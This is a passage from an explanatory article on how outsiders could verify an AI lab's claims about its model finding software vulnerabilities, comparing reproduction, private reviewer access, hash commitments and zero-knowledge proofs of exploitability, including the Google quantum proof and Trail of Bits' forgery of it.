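Researchers without access to Mythos Preview can test other models on the flaws that Anthropic has made public. The security company AISLE claimed that some small models that anyone can download recognised several of these flaws. This counts against the idea that only Mythos Preview could have found them, but how strongly depends on how much code AISLE gave the models, since recognising a flaw in one suspicious function is far easier than finding it among thousands of files.

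A failed attempt to reproduce a discovery wouldn't show much either. If one run in a thousand finds the OpenBSD flaw, as the April figures suggest, a researcher who paid for 100 runs would have about a 90% chance of missing it, even with the same model. The successful run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed.

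Finding a flaw and exploiting it are also separate skills. Carlini and colleagues write that an outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but only with human guidance, whereas Mythos Preview needed none. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws with CVE identifiers was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could mean that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, or that Anthropic and its partners were spending far more on the search. A fair comparison would give an older model the same budget and code. The curl findings suggest that the gain from Mythos Preview may be small on code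 that has already been searched well.

### Giving reviewers private access

Some companies can see more details than the public. Mozilla, a Glasswing partner, thought Mythos Preview was as good as an elite security researcher, but said it had found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare, which also had access, noticed that the model produced few false positives. Such reports are useful because these companies know their own code, but they are also Anthropic's partners, and most of their evidence stays private too.

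The security professionals Anthropic approved under its October programme can test what the current models do, but that access doesn't let them check what an earlier model found in April. A reviewer would have to read the secret documents to do that, and hashes would make the review much more convincing.

The reviewer could pick 100 of the 7,349 hashes at random. Anthropic would hand over those 100 documents in confidence, and the reviewer would check each against its hash and try to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic couldn't choose its best findings or replace a weak document with a better one. If 90 of the 100 passed, the rate for the whole ledger would be about 90%, give or take six percentage points. The public would still have to trust the reviewer.

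### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets you convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a colour-blind friend has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them, and you want to prove that the colours differ. The friend hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

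*Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the finder of an exploit for a public program can give a proof that it works, which anyone can check without seeing the exploit. The finder states what the exploit achieves, for example that the program jumps to an address of the vendor's choice, which should be impossible. The finder then runs the exploit in a simulated processor and records every step. The proof shows that each step follows from the one before under the processor's rules, that every value read from memory is the last one written there, and that the run ends in the forbidden state.

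People who report flaws to bug bounty programs often use a video as evidence, which is easy to fake. With a proof that keeps the exploit hidden, the company could agree on a price and set the money aside before it sees the exploit. Green and colleagues also suggest publishing proofs about old products that nobody maintains. The researcher who found the flaw in the infusion pumps could use such a proof to convince hospitals that the danger was real without publishing the malformed command.

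The method is slow and produces large proofs. Green and colleagues tested it on practice exercises for the MSP430, a small chip with 27 kinds of instruction. They could prove 216 instructions per second, and each instruction added 119 kilobytes to the proof. At that rate, a billion instructions, which an ordinary computer runs in about a second, would take 54 days and produce 119 terabytes. But Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, produced proofs for known flaws in larger, real programs, including Heartbleed in an old version of OpenSSL.

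A valid proof can still be meaningless if the finder chooses the wrong statement to prove. For example, the "forbidden" state may be one that the program reaches in normal use. Some defences also rely on chance, such as loading a program at a random address. A finder working alone could secretly retry an unreliable exploit until it worked, then prove only the successful run. The vendor can prevent this by choosing the random values itself. The method can't cover flaws in the physical behaviour of a chip, such as Spectre. The proof also has to name the program, so it gives attackers more information than a hash does.

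### Google's proof about quantum computers

In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof in a real disclosure, to support a claim about quantum computing rather than a software exploit. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced that a future quantum computer could break the encryption behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the hardware previously estimated. They kept the design of the calculation secret and published the proof instead. They argue that unsupported claims of this kind can themselves do harm, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence.

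The proof covers only part of what Google announced. It shows that Google had a design for one repeated step of the attack, that the design stayed within stated limits on size and number of operations, and that it gave the right answer for 9,024 random inputs. A design that failed on one input in a thousand would pass that test only about once in 8,300 tries. The estimate that the whole attack would take minutes also depends on assumptions about machines that nobody has built yet.

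Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a forged proof that it had an even better design. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the forgery exploited flaws in Google's checking program. Some malformed instructions ran without being counted, and others did things that no quantum computer can do. The proof passed Google's verification even though the design it described supposedly used none of the most resource-intensive operations. Trail of Bits could have claimed a more believable number just as easily. Google fixed the program, and the forgery doesn't cast doubt on Google's scientific result.

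Other proof systems have had similar problems. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, a 2026 study of the software that produces such proofs, found 14 previously unknown flaws that undermined the guarantee that a proven statement is true. The maintainers have patched all of them. According to Trail of Bits, the method redistributes trust instead of removing it, because readers rely on programming languages, compilers and cryptographers instead of scientific experts. The Trail of Bits researcher found the flaws in Google's checking program only because Google had published it, so anyone who keeps a design secret should at least publish the means of checking it.

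### What each method can support

In the table, "existence" means that the flaw is real, and "priority" means that somebody knew about it by a certain date.

| Method | Existence | Priority | Severity | Success rate | Comparison between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Not by itself | Yes, from the day others could see the hash | No | Only if it covers every attempt | No |
| Review by firms the company hires | Yes, if readers trust the firms | No | Yes, though maintainers may disagree | Only for the findings reviewed | Only if the firms review several models' findings |
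| Outside tests with secret tasks | Not for flaws in real products | No | No | Yes, on those tasks | Yes, with equal budgets |
| Independent reproduction | Yes, once the details are public | No | Yes | Only with many runs | Yes, with the same code and budget |
| Private access for reviewers | Yes, for the findings they see | Only with an earlier hash | Yes | Yes, if they also see the failures | Yes, if they can run each model |
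| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, if the proving software is sound | Yes, from the day of publication | Only the effect it states | No | No |
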